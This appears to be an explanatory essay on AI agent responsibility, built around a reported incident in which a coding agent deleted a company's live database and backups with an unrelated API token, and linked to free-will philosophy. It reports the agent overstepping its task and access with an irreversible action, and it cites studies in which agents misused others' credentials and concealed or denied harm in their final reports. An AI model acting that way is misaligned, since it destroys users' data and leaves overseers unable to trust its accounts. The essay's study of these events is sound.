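# Attributing responsibility when an AI agent could have acted otherwise

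## What does it mean to ask whether an AI agent could have acted otherwise?

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a web service, together with the software that runs it. When an agent causes harm, people ask whether it could have acted otherwise, as courts and philosophers have long asked about human beings. Engineers can often return an agent to roughly the moment of choice by restoring a saved point in its run and letting it continue from there, which nobody can do with a person. By repeating this, they can estimate the percentage of runs in which the agent acts differently. It is harder to say how much that percentage has to do with responsibility, partly because philosophers dispute whether alternatives matter to responsibility at all, and partly because "could it have acted otherwise?" has several meanings.

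On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, the copy of the software where developers try out changes before customers see them, when it encountered a credential mismatch. By Crane's account, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, looked for a way to do so, and found an API token (a string of characters that authorizes commands to an outside service) in a file unrelated to the job. It then sent one delete command to Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's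 data. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live database and its backups, which were stored on the same volume.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could delete anything. He complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that narrower tokens existed, but that this one had access to the whole account and the steps for creating a token had not made the choice obvious. This answers only part of Crane's complaint, because the narrower tokens restrict access by workspace, project or environment, and a token for managing domains also needed a limit on the kind of command. Crane accepted some of the blame. "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer," he said, in a reply that PC Gamer reprinted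 in *Here we go again*. Railway recovered the data within days. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, described the agent to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, as a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions.

Crane also asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had checked nothing, and had broken every rule it had. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautioned that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, though many readers took the reply for a confession. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer evidence for distrusting such explanations. The study rebuilt reported agent incidents offline and ran current models on them. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions with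 Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message left out the harm or denied it. An agent that so often fails to report what it did is also an unreliable source on why it did it, even when it admits fault.

### How an AI agent produces an action

The same process produced the delete command and the confession, but from different inputs, because by the time of the confession the deletion had happened and an angry customer was asking about it.

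Each step starts from a *state*, which includes the standing instructions, the user's task, the list of tools, everything the agent has written and done so far, and the tool results. It also includes external files and services, which the model receives information about only through those results. The software feeds the text in this state to the language model, which computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software uses them to draw one token at random, adds it to the text and repeats. Once the text contains a complete tool call, such as a command to search a folder, the software carries out the call and appends the result. This creates a new state, and the loop starts over. In the loop that Wang and colleagues built for their tests, the model gives one action per turn, with a limit of 10 to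 26 turns. A *run* is the whole sequence of states, actions and tool results, down to the final outcome.

How much chance enters depends on a setting called *temperature*. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

When the software chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by 2, it draws the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time at temperature 1, about 98% at 0.5, and about 73% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100%. The draws are usually pseudorandom, meaning that the computer calculates a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value, the *random seed*. The same seed therefore gives the same sequence of draws.

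The *policy* is the set of probabilities with which the model picks each possible next action in a given state. An action is a string of tokens, so the probability of one particular wording *a* in state *s* is a product:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_k p(a_k \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{k-1})$$

Each factor depends on the tokens already drawn, so an early draw can determine much of what follows. Once the model has begun to write a plan to look for another key, it tends to complete the plan and issue the command that ends it.

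### What people want the answer for

"Responsible" covers at least four things, and a fact that settles one of them may be beside the point for another.

*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to an outcome, with no judgement of fault. People establish it to explain an event and prevent similar ones. At PocketOS, the many contributors included the agent's command, the token on Crane's machine, an interface that deleted data immediately, and backups stored with the original data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists Cursor, its maker Anysphere and Anthropic as the alleged developers, PocketOS and Crane as the deployers, and PocketOS among those harmed.

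*Moral responsibility* means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an act. It is part of how people deal with one another when they resent, apologise, demand reasons and forgive. Crane's post contains a lot of blame, nearly all of it aimed at companies. Cooper's use of "rogue" directs blame at the agent instead, though whether an agent can be a fitting target of blame is an open question.

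*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. It determines who ends up with the loss and gives people a motive to take care. Someone who did nothing blameworthy can still be liable, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's negligence.

*Corrective training* is further training meant only to make a model less likely to repeat a harmful act. A developer who finds that a model tends to pick up stray tokens has reason to train against it whether or not anyone was to blame, and just as much reason if the token gave access to nothing. Railway likewise repaired its own software regardless of blame, changing the delete command within days, while Cooper was still calling the customer's AI rogue.

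### Four readings of the question

The question "Could the agent have acted otherwise?" is incomplete until we specify what stays fixed and what may vary. We can do this in at least four ways.

(a) In an *exact replay*, everything is the same, including the random draws, so the computation gives the same command and the agent could not have acted otherwise. If a replay on real hardware gives a different command, something was not the same. But on this reading, the agent also could not have acted otherwise when it did any of the harmless things it did that afternoon, so we cannot use the question to distinguish a reckless act from a careful one.

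(b) *Fresh draw.* The software draws again from the same state. The answer is now a probability, which cannot be determined for PocketOS from the public record. One run shows that the probability of deletion was above zero, but it might have been one in ten thousand or nine in ten. Other incidents suggest that both rare and likely failures occur. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions, returned to the first harmful step in each, and let the same model choose again five times. They classed only 14 as rare slips, in which the model seldom repeated the step. Doing the same for PocketOS would require detailed records of the original session. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), an analysis of how to reconstruct losses that AI systems cause, lists what would strengthen the evidence in this case, including linked records of the prompts, the agent's plan, its tool calls and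 the credentials.

(c) *Different reasons.* The agent's instructions or information are different. Crane's agent already had rules against destructive commands that the user had not asked for, so in that run at least, having a rule was not enough. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards referred to commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. A rule that explicitly mentioned storage volumes might or might not have worked better. If the agent did take the volume to belong to staging, as it later said, then a tool result stating that the volume held live customer data could well have changed what it did next. This is a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have happened in this very case had something been different. It may be true even if rerunning the agent from the original state would nearly always have ended in deletion.

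(d) *Different design or deployment.* People build the agent differently or use it in a different setting. On this reading the answer for PocketOS is plainly yes, though sometimes the change affects the harm and not the act. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through its programming interface would stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted from the dashboard already did. If an agent in the same state sent the same command today, the company would get its data back. The experiments of Wang and colleagues have the same feature. They rebuilt a 2025 incident in which a coding agent from Replit wiped a production database, and made a second version in which the software tests used a temporary database. Running the tests was a normal thing to do in both versions, but current models destroyed the live records in about half the sessions of the first and in none of the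 15 sessions of the second.

So it matters whose alternatives are under discussion. In the design reading, they belong mostly to people, some of whom had warning. Anthropic had observed "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" by Claude Opus 4.6 in internal use, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. The model's system card (Anthropic, 2026) dates that report to 10 February, ten weeks before the deletion. Railway's manual described the danger. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee quoted it to tell a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that the delete command was immediate and permanent. This evidence bears a good deal on what Anthropic, Railway and PocketOS could have done, but not on what the agent would have done with a fresh draw.

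### A simplified example with invented numbers

PocketOS supplies one run and no probabilities. A made-up case is easier to reason about. A company asks a coding agent to repair something in staging, and the run that goes wrong has three steps:

1. The agent meets a credential error.
2. It decides to use another credential that it has found.
3. It calls the delete command, and the company's database is gone.

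This is simpler than the real incident, in which, if Crane is right, the agent had decided on deletion before it looked for a token. Now suppose that engineers run the agent 200 times from the beginning, with the same task, instructions and files, and that 14 of the runs end in deletion. The observed rate is 7%, and a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 4% to 11%.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, measured something like step 2. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another model play the user and supply the tool results from there. In one scenario, the service rejected the agent's own credential while a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent misused the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 continuations. The invented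 deletion rate of 7% is therefore on the high side, since deletion requires a further step. The two rates also measure different things. Lim and Neo continued each session once per model, so their rate measures how often an agent oversteps across many situations, whereas the 200 invented runs all begin from the same situation.

If the engineers replayed any of the 14 invented deletions with its original random draws, the agent would delete the database every time. With fresh draws, the database survives in 186 of 200 runs, so in the fresh-draw sense the agent could have acted otherwise from the start of the run. Once the agent has picked up the second credential, though, its chance of deleting the database may be far higher than 7%, because that figure combines the chance of taking the credential with the chance of what follows. The runs also don't test the different-reasons and design readings,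 since all 200 had the same instructions and the same credential within reach. To test those readings, the engineers would have to change something and run the agent again.

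## Does responsibility require the ability to act otherwise?

The hypothetical coding agent left the database intact in 186 of 200 runs. This bears on moral responsibility only if responsibility requires alternatives, as philosophers long assumed. According to the *principle of alternative possibilities*, someone is morally responsible for an act only if they could have acted differently.

Ordinary excuses seem to rely on the principle that people are responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), Kurt steals John's lunch in the cafeteria. We blame him until we learn that a bully forced him to do it, or that someone had brainwashed him. The principle appears to explain why "I couldn't help it" is a good defence in such cases.

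There is also an argument from the idea, usually credited to Kant, that "ought" implies "can". Suppose that Kristin robs a bank:

1. If Kristin is blameworthy for robbing the bank, she ought not to have robbed it.
2. If she ought not to have robbed it, she could have refrained.
3. Therefore, if she is blameworthy, she could have refrained.

This argument covers only blame. Someone who does a good deed has done what she ought, so nothing follows about whether she could have done something else. Susan Wolf holds that blame requires alternatives but praise does not. David Widerker turns the idea behind the argument into a question the accused can ask the accuser, "What should I have done instead?" If an AI agent deletes a database, an easy answer is that it should have stopped and asked, which is probably why replays seem so relevant.

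Those who hold that responsibility requires the ability to act otherwise usually accept that an earlier chance to avoid the act is enough. A drunk man who cannot control his fists may still be to blame for a punch, because he could have stayed sober. Such an earlier choice is harder to find for an AI agent, because its dispositions come from training that people designed.

The excuses are weaker evidence than they seem, though. If Kurt has been brainwashed, he has lost his alternatives, but he also no longer acts on his own judgement. To find out which loss excuses him, we would need a case in which someone has lost only their alternatives.

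### Does determinism take the alternatives away?

If responsibility needs alternatives, it matters whether anyone has them. Van Inwagen (1975) argued in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* that nobody does if determinism is true. He defines determinism as the thesis that a complete description of the world at any one instant, together with the laws of physics, entails a complete description of it at every other instant.

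His example is a judge who can prevent an execution by raising his right hand at a certain time *T*. The judge deliberates calmly, under no pressure and with nothing wrong with his arm, and keeps his hand down. Let *P*<sub>0</sub> describe the state of the world at some instant before the judge's birth, let *P* describe its state at *T*, and let *L* be all the laws of physics joined into one statement. What philosophers now call the Consequence Argument then runs:

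1. If determinism is true, *P*<sub>0</sub> and *L* together entail *P*.
2. If the judge had raised his hand at *T*, *P* would be false.
3. If (2) is true, then if the judge could have raised his hand at *T*, he could have rendered *P* false.
4. If he could have rendered *P* false, and *P*<sub>0</sub> and *L* together entail *P*, then he could have rendered the combination of *P*<sub>0</sub> and *L* false.
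5. If he could have rendered that combination false, he could have rendered *L* false.
6. He could not have rendered *L* false.
7. Therefore, if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand at *T*.

The first premise follows from the definition, and the second holds because a world with the hand up is in a different state. The fourth holds because whatever makes *P* false also makes false anything that entails *P*. The fifth rests on the fixity of the past. *P*<sub>0</sub> concerns only what happened before the judge was born, so he can falsify the combination only by falsifying the laws. Van Inwagen defends the sixth by arguing that nobody can falsify a law of physics. If a physicist could build a machine that sent protons faster than light, then "nothing travels faster than light" would not be a law, even if nobody ever built the machine.

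Compatibilists, who think free will and determinism can both be real, have attacked several of these steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out several replies, including David Lewis's, which distinguishes the ability to break a law of nature from the ability to do something such that, if one did it, the laws would have been slightly different. Only the first would take magic. Lewis credits the judge with only the second, weaker ability, and in that sense premise 6 is false. The two sides still disagree about whether the weaker ability is worth having.

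When an AI agent acts in a seeded run, it has no control over what determines its output, such as the random seed and the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training). We can defend blaming a swindler by pointing out that nobody waits for physicists to settle whether determinism is true, but we already know that a seeded run is deterministic. The agent's case differs from the judge's in that a seed is not a law of nature, and engineers change it every time they resample. But this difference does not help someone convinced by van Inwagen. The 186 harmless runs drew different random numbers, so they had slightly different pasts from the 14 deletions, and they do not show that the agent could have acted otherwise given the past it had.

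### "If it had chosen to"

An older way to reconcile alternatives with determinism is to reinterpret the word "could". Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace this *conditional analysis* from David Hume through G. E. Moore (1912) to A. J. Ayer (1954). On this view, "she could have done otherwise" means that she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to. This is compatible with determinism because it concerns only what would have followed from a different choice. The analysis also captures a difference we care about between the judge, who would have raised his hand if he had chosen to, and a paralysed judge, who would not have.

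Van Inwagen anticipated this and suggested rewriting every "could have" in his argument in the conditional form. If all the premises are still true, the conclusion still follows. If one of them is now false, the rewriting has changed its meaning, because he has already argued that the original premise is true. He admitted that this answer is only as good as his arguments for the premises.

Keith Lehrer published a more damaging objection in 1968, that a person may be unable to make the choice in the first place. It can be true that she would do something if she chose to, that she cannot do it unless she chooses to, and that she cannot choose to. The last two statements imply that she cannot do it, but under the conditional analysis the first implies that she can. In a standard illustration, Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond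 puppy and a black one, and she happily takes the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she could not have wanted to.

Engineers could easily make the same mistake with the invented agent. Suppose they stop a run just before the delete command, write the first few words of a request for permission into the agent's output, and let it continue. The agent completes the request and waits for a reply. So if the agent had begun to ask, it would have asked. But the engineers wrote those first words, and if the agent's policy gives them a probability of practically zero in that state, its position is much like Danielle's.

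Some compatibilists, known as the new dispositionalists, have repaired the idea. Michael Smith, Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin treat an ability as a disposition or a bundle of dispositions, like the fragility of a glass that never breaks. To decide whether someone was able to do otherwise, they hold fixed the internal structure that produces her actions and ask what it would produce over a suitable range of circumstances. On this view, Danielle is unable to pick up the blond puppy because the fault is in that structure.

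### Frankfurt's attack on the principle

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, set aside the question of what "could" means and denied that responsibility requires the ability to act otherwise. Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, counts Frankfurt's argument among the most influential in contemporary philosophy.

He began with threats. Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does that very thing. If fear makes Jones forget his own decision, and he acts from fear alone, he is not responsible for the act. But suppose that the threat would have been enough to move him, and that in fact he acts only on his earlier decision. Frankfurt holds him fully responsible, although he would have given in anyway. A critic can reply that Jones was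 still free to defy the threat and take the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changed the example:

1. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, but would rather not show his hand.
2. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and looks for a sign of which way the decision will go. Perhaps Jones's face always twitches before he decides one way and never before he decides the other.
3. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will make him decide on it and carry it out, by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Readers may choose whatever method would, on their own theory, leave Jones unable to do otherwise.
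4. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons and performs it. Black does nothing.

Jones could not have avoided the action, but he acted just as he would have without Black. It seems absurd to excuse him because of Black, who never intervened. Frankfurt argues that being unable to do otherwise has no bearing on responsibility when it played no part in causing the action. He proposed replacing the principle with one that excuses people who acted as they did *only because* they had no alternative. The new principle still excuses the Jones who acted out of terror.

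Some critics replied that Black had still left Jones an alternative. Jones could at least have shown an inclination to act otherwise. Or, as Naylor argued, he could have failed to perform the action *on his own*, since Black would then have made him do it. John Martin Fischer calls these alternatives "flickers of freedom" and thinks them too slight to matter. If Black steps in, he controls Jones, and it is hard to see how the possibility of being controlled could make Jones responsible for what he did by himself. Defenders of the flicker answer that it need not be an action, as long as it shows that nothing determined Jones to act as he did.

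Robert Kane and Widerker raised a more serious objection about the twitch. If the twitch determines the decision, then an earlier cause has settled what Jones will do, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If the twitch does not determine the decision, Jones can still change course after Black has seen it and relaxed, so he has a real alternative. Fischer replies to the deterministic version that even if Jones is not responsible, Black cannot be the reason, because Black never intervened. This reply defends Frankfurt's diagnosis but gives up the clear verdict that Jones is responsible, which made the example persuasive.

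Alfred Mele and David Robb tried to construct a case in which Black doesn't rely on a sign of what Jones will decide. In their version, Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a set moment unless Jones makes the same decision on his own at that moment. Jones does so, through deliberation that nothing determines. Critics respond that the process can guarantee the result only by blocking every path in the brain to a different decision, and they doubt that this differs from determining the decision.

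Derk Pereboom's example also uses a device triggered by a sign, but the sign is different. Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. He will refrain only if a strong moral reason occurs to him, and perhaps not even then. Unknown to him, a device in his brain would make him cheat if such a reason occurred to him. None does, though one could have at any moment, and he cheats without the device intervening. The absence of the reason up to any given moment does not determine his choice, so Kane and Widerker's deterministic case does not obviously apply. Joe's one alternative is to have the moral thought, which is not the same as declining to cheat. Widerker and others have objected to this version too, and there is little consensus.

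### A wrapper that never had to act

Frankfurt remarked in a footnote that a machine could take Black's place. Suppose that a manager at the invented company wants the database deleted and the coding agent blamed. The manager installs a *wrapper*, a program that reads everything the model writes before it takes effect. If the model begins to ask for permission, the wrapper replaces its words with the delete command. In this version of the example, the agent spared the database in all 186 harmless runs by stopping to ask.

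In the run that the company investigates, the model never begins to ask. It meets the credential error, takes the other credential and sends the delete command, which the wrapper passes on unchanged. Engineers then replay the case in two ways, with these invented results:

| What the engineers replay | Deletions in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| The whole system, wrapper included | 200 |
| The bare model with its ordinary tools and no wrapper | 14 |

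Both results are correct. They differ because the engineers drew the agent's boundary in different places. An AI agent includes the software that runs the model, so one could count the wrapper as part of the agent, and then the agent had no alternative. One could also count a program that overrules the model as part of the agent's surroundings, as Black is part of Jones's. Vihvelin calls an ability *narrow* if it depends only on the agent's internal constitution and *wide* if it also depends on the agent's surroundings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains. If the agent is only the model, it had the narrow ability to leave the database alone but lacked the wide one.

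The boundary can be just as unclear in less sinister systems. If a coding tool is set to approve every permission request automatically, an agent that asks to delete something will get approval and may well go on to delete it. A report that the agent "always deleted" is therefore hard to interpret unless the engineers also state which other programs were running with the model.

If Frankfurt is right, the finding that the agent had no alternative does not excuse it in the run under investigation, because the same computation would have produced the same command without the wrapper. Whether the agent would be a fitting target of blame without the wrapper is a separate question, but if it would be, the wrapper does not change that. If the model instead begins to ask and the wrapper substitutes the delete command, the database disappears only because of the wrapper, and the blame belongs with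 the manager. More samples will not show which kind of run the original was, because the rate is 200 out of 200 either way. The engineers need the original run's log, or an exact replay, to see whether the wrapper intervened.

Kane and Widerker's objection also applies to the wrapper. It responds only after the first words of a request, by which point the model has already started to do something better, so the model had more than a flicker of an alternative. A wrapper on Pereboom's pattern would respond earlier. If the agent never asks without first noting in its plan that the volume might hold live data, that note can trigger the wrapper. A wrapper that had the random seed could even run a copy of the model ahead of time to predict its output. This would leave no alternative, but only because the output was already determined, and someone who thinks that determinism excludes responsibility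 would never have held the agent responsible. The wrapper example should therefore persuade mainly people who do not already hold that view.

The answer also depends on what the agent is supposed to be responsible for. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from van Inwagen, Bob watches a robbery from his house and decides not to bother calling the police, not knowing that every phone in the city is dead. He does not seem responsible for failing to call, though he may be for failing to try. Likewise, no request from the wrapped agent could have reached anyone, so it is odd to fault the agent for not obtaining permission, but less odd to fault it for not beginning to ask.

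The loss of the database is a different case, because it would have happened whatever the model wrote. Van Inwagen proposed that a person is responsible for a consequence only if she could have prevented it. By that standard, the agent is not responsible for the loss, though it may be responsible for the act. In William Rowe's counterexample, you throw a switch that sends a train down a track where it kills a dog, and somebody else was ready to throw the switch if you had not. Rowe still holds you responsible for the death. Intuitions vary, and they also depend on what being able to prevent something requires, such as a strategy that works whatever others do.

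### What each position would want a test to measure

The simple conditional analysis has not survived, but most of the other positions have, and they call for different tests.

Those who follow Frankfurt want to know what produced the act in the actual run. An engineer can help by removing a suspected constraint and checking whether the act still happens the same way. Fischer and Mark Ravizza would ask whether the process that produced the act responds to reasons, which is part of what they call guidance control. Like the new dispositionalists, they set the intervener aside when they examine the process, but they do not infer that the agent could have done otherwise. For all of them, the invented 7% is at most indirect evidence.

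Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argued that one can also accept Frankfurt's point and still think that determinism excludes responsibility. Pereboom takes this view. He thinks responsibility depends on whether the agent is the ultimate source of what it does. Replays do little to settle this, since each one starts from a state that training and instructions have already shaped.

The new dispositionalists keep the principle of alternative possibilities, in a form that the model can satisfy without its wrapper. They would want engineers to remove the wrapper, leave the model unchanged and test it in widely varied circumstances, since two hundred runs of one situation would be only a start.

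Accepting both the principle and the Consequence Argument leads to the most demanding test, which is to show that the same past could have led to different acts. No replay of a seeded program can pass, because an exact replay gives a single outcome and a fresh pseudorandom draw changes the past. This may not hold if Christian List is right that an agent can have real alternatives at the level of psychology while the physics allows only one outcome. Engineers could replace the seed with a physical source of randomness, such as radioactive decay. If that source is truly undetermined, the same past could lead either to a deletion or to a question, though the decay, and not obviously the agent, would settle which.

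## Is drawing a different output the same as being able to choose differently?

Van Inwagen, who uses his Consequence Argument to argue that no one could act otherwise in a deterministic world, does not think chance would help. His *rollback argument* of 2000 uses a thought experiment that looks a lot like resampling, which means rerunning an AI agent from a saved point. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth. Nothing determines her choice, and she tells the truth. God then returns the universe to exactly its state a minute earlier, lets events go forward again, and repeats this a thousand times.

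Van Inwagen expects the proportion of truthful replays to settle at some value, say one half. Someone who had watched 726 replays would almost inevitably think that chance alone would decide the next one. But the 727th replay starts from the same state as the original choice, so if chance decides that replay, it also decided the original choice. The same reasoning applies even if God never replays anything. Van Inwagen still believes that people have free will. According to Shabo's *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, van Inwagen accepts it as a mystery because he cannot find a solution to the problem.

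The worry, which philosophers call the *luck objection*, does not depend on replays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes someone who decides to steal, though until that moment there was a chance that she would not. In another possible world, exactly like ours up to the decision, she refrains. Nothing about her before the decision explains the difference, so the difference is luck, and she cannot be responsible for luck.

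### How libertarians reply

In this debate, a libertarian is someone who thinks that we have free will and that free will requires determinism to be false. *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument* (Bernáth and Tőzsér, 2020) sorts libertarian replies to the rollback argument by which part of it they reject.

Event-causal libertarians accept that chance plays a part in decisions and deny that this is a problem. They hold that a person's reasons cause her decision without guaranteeing it. The last step in the brain could even be random, as long as her own beliefs and desires caused it in the right way. Christopher Franklin adds that her reasons explain whichever choice she makes. The thief stole because she wanted money, and if she had refrained, her wish to act rightly would have explained that. A sceptic can answer that she wanted the money just as much in the world where she refrained.

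Robert Kane considers someone torn between duty and temptation. He suggests she is trying to make both choices at once, so whichever she makes, she succeeds at something she was trying to do. He compares her to a man who hits a glass tabletop to shatter it. If the glass breaks, the man broke it, even if it was undetermined whether it would break. Critics reply that trying to make two incompatible choices seems irrational, and that we hold the man responsible only because we assume he struck the glass freely. Kane says earlier free choices shaped her efforts, but this leaves the earliest efforts unexplained. Alfred Mele thinks this problem is smaller than it looks, because responsibility can start small and accumulate. A young boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves a little credit, even if there was a chance he would take it.

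Agent-causal libertarians deny that the outcome is due to chance. They hold that Alice herself causes her decision, and that this cannot be reduced to events inside her causing it. Timothy O'Connor accepts that such decisions have probabilities. He might have a 0.8 probability of joining his students at the pub, but he can still resist the inclination, and the 0.8 is only a prediction of how often he would go. Bernáth and Tőzsér object that if Alice settles the outcome of every replay, she also settles the whole sequence and therefore the ratio, which leaves nothing for the probability to explain. This objection gives agent-causal libertarians a reason to agree with Carl Ginet and E. J. Lowe, who deny that free choices have such probabilities and so see no reason to expect the ratio to converge.

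### Where resampling differs from the rollback

Pruss (2022) lists three possible results of a very long series of replays: the proportion settles somewhere between 0 and 1, every choice comes out the same, or the proportion never settles. It is an assumption that the proportion settles for Alice, but for an AI agent this follows from how the software works. If every replay starts from the same state, the tools respond the same way and the draws are independent, then by the law of large numbers the observed rate approaches the probability that the policy fixes. Ginet's and Lowe's reply is therefore not available for an AI agent.

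Another difference is that God changes nothing between replays, whereas engineers who take fresh draws change the random numbers. Those numbers usually come from a pseudorandom generator outside the neural network. Suppose the next word can only be "ask" or "use", with probabilities of 93% and 7%. The network computes the scores behind these probabilities, and the generator supplies a number between 0 and 1. The software writes "ask" if the number is below 0.93 and "use" otherwise. A draw of 0.41 leads to a question and a draw of 0.95 to the other credential, though the network's computation up to that point is the same in both cases. Unlike in the luck objection, something accounts for the difference between the two outcomes, but it is a random number and not anything the agent believed or wanted.

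Shabo describes a person in a similar position. Clara turns a key on a machine that randomly lights a red or a white lamp, and nobody would say that it is up to her which one lights. Without her knowledge, scientists have put a device in her head. When it activates, it scrambles the signals involved in her deliberation and makes her equally likely to turn the key or decline. Her choice then seems no more up to her than the colour of the lamp. Shabo challenges libertarians about free will to explain why an ordinary undetermined choice is any more up to her than that.

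The sampler resembles Clara's implant in some ways, but the implant replaces the odds her own deliberation would have given, while the sampler applies the odds the network computed. The hypothetical 7% deletion rate is therefore a fact about the agent in a way that Clara's 50% is not about her. Still, the network sets only the odds of an outcome, not the outcome itself, so one might conclude, with Keshet, that sampling is not choosing. It would also be odd to think better of the agent in the 186 harmless runs than in the 14 deletions, since all 200 began with the same policy in the same state.

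Another difference favours the agent. Alice makes one decision, but a run can contain thousands of draws, and the network processes the result of each before the next. If a draw puts a rash plan into the text, the network can still give a high probability to words that correct it. Mele sketches a kind of free will in which chance affects only which considerations come to mind, while the person's judgement may determine what she then does. An agent would fit this pattern if an early draw determined whether its plan mentioned that the volume might be live, and its action then followed almost automatically. But Mele also requires that nothing wholly external to the agent guaranteed the decision beforehand. In a seeded run, the weights, inputs and seed, all supplied by people, together guarantee it.

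### Christian List's alternatives at the level of agency

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks that it does not matter whether the underlying program is random. On his account, a person, an animal or an AI system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. *Intentional agency.* It acts towards goals, on the basis of states that work as beliefs and desires.
2. *Alternative possibilities.* It has different courses of action open to it.
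3. *Causal control.* Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as meeting them. He adapts this method from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that if we can usefully and extensively predict something by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, that makes it an agent. List instead treats such success as evidence of a real capacity, much as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

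Even the first condition is disputed for language models, because they may give inconsistent answers to different prompts and so seem to have no stable beliefs. List replies by drawing on Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that an accurate picture of the world can help a model predict text, so training may well produce states that work as beliefs. They regard whether it has done so as largely an empirical question.

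List argues that the second condition comes with the first. When we explain an act by someone's reasons, we assume that they had several options, weighed them in light of their goals and took one. A deterministic program seems to rule this out, because its state at each moment fixes what it does next. List answers that "possible" means possible *given some state*, and that we can describe the state finely or coarsely. A fine description of a computer covers every operation in its circuits. A coarse one covers the agent's beliefs, goals and options, and many different fine states fit the same coarse state. Let *M* be the set of fine states that fit the agent's present beliefs and goals, and let *f*(*m*) be the action to which fine state *m* leads. The actions open to the agent are then

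$$A = \{\, f(m) : m \in M \,\}$$

Each *m* leads to exactly one action, so the program is deterministic. The agent still has alternatives if *A* contains more than one action. In the invented case, *M* might include every state in which the agent has met the credential error, wants staging to work and knows of a second credential, whatever the random seed. Some seeds lead to deletion and others do not, so the agent can either delete or not, even though replaying any one seed always gives the same result.

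Someone who accepts the Consequence Argument will object that people are still bound by the parts of the past that a description leaves out. List thinks that this objection relies on a stricter standard than the one we apply to people. A judge who holds someone responsible for a crime does not require them to have controlled everything that formed their character. Another worry is that things without free will also have alternatives of this kind. For example, a coarse description of a tossed coin leaves both heads and tails possible. The coin lacks free will because it has no beliefs or goals, so List's account relies mostly on the agency condition to distinguish things that have free will from things that don't.

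An agent can meet List's third condition and still face the luck objection. The condition requires two counterfactuals to be true. List's intention to vote "yes" controls his raised arm if he would not have raised it without the intention, and would have raised it with the intention in other similar circumstances. Suppose the agent in the invented runs deletes the database whenever, and only when, it forms an intention to use the second credential. Its intention then controls the deletion in List's sense. But all 200 runs began with the same instructions and files, and nothing in the agent's initial beliefs and goals explains why it formed the intention in 14 of them.

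List denies that his account gives free will to a chess computer, which surveys the legal moves and picks the one that scores best. He argues that we should ascribe free will only where treating a system as a choosing agent gives a clearly better explanation. We can explain the computer, like a thermostat, just as well without mentioning choice, by describing it as a machine that maps each position on the board to the next. But he notes in a footnote that if we need the computer's objective to state the rule for this mapping, we may not have eliminated choice from the explanation. The comparison also depends on which explanations people are able to give. If researchers one day explain a coding agent's actions well in terms of its circuits, List's evidence for its free will becomes weaker, even though the agent has not changed.

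Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, argued in 2025 that present agents already meet the same three conditions. He discussed Voyager, an agent built on a language model that plays the video game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", an imaginary assassin drone. Martela argues that we can understand and predict both only by assuming that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions, and he thinks this broadly applies to current agents built on language models. He calls what they have *functional* free will, as distinct from *physical* free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* reprints his university's announcement.

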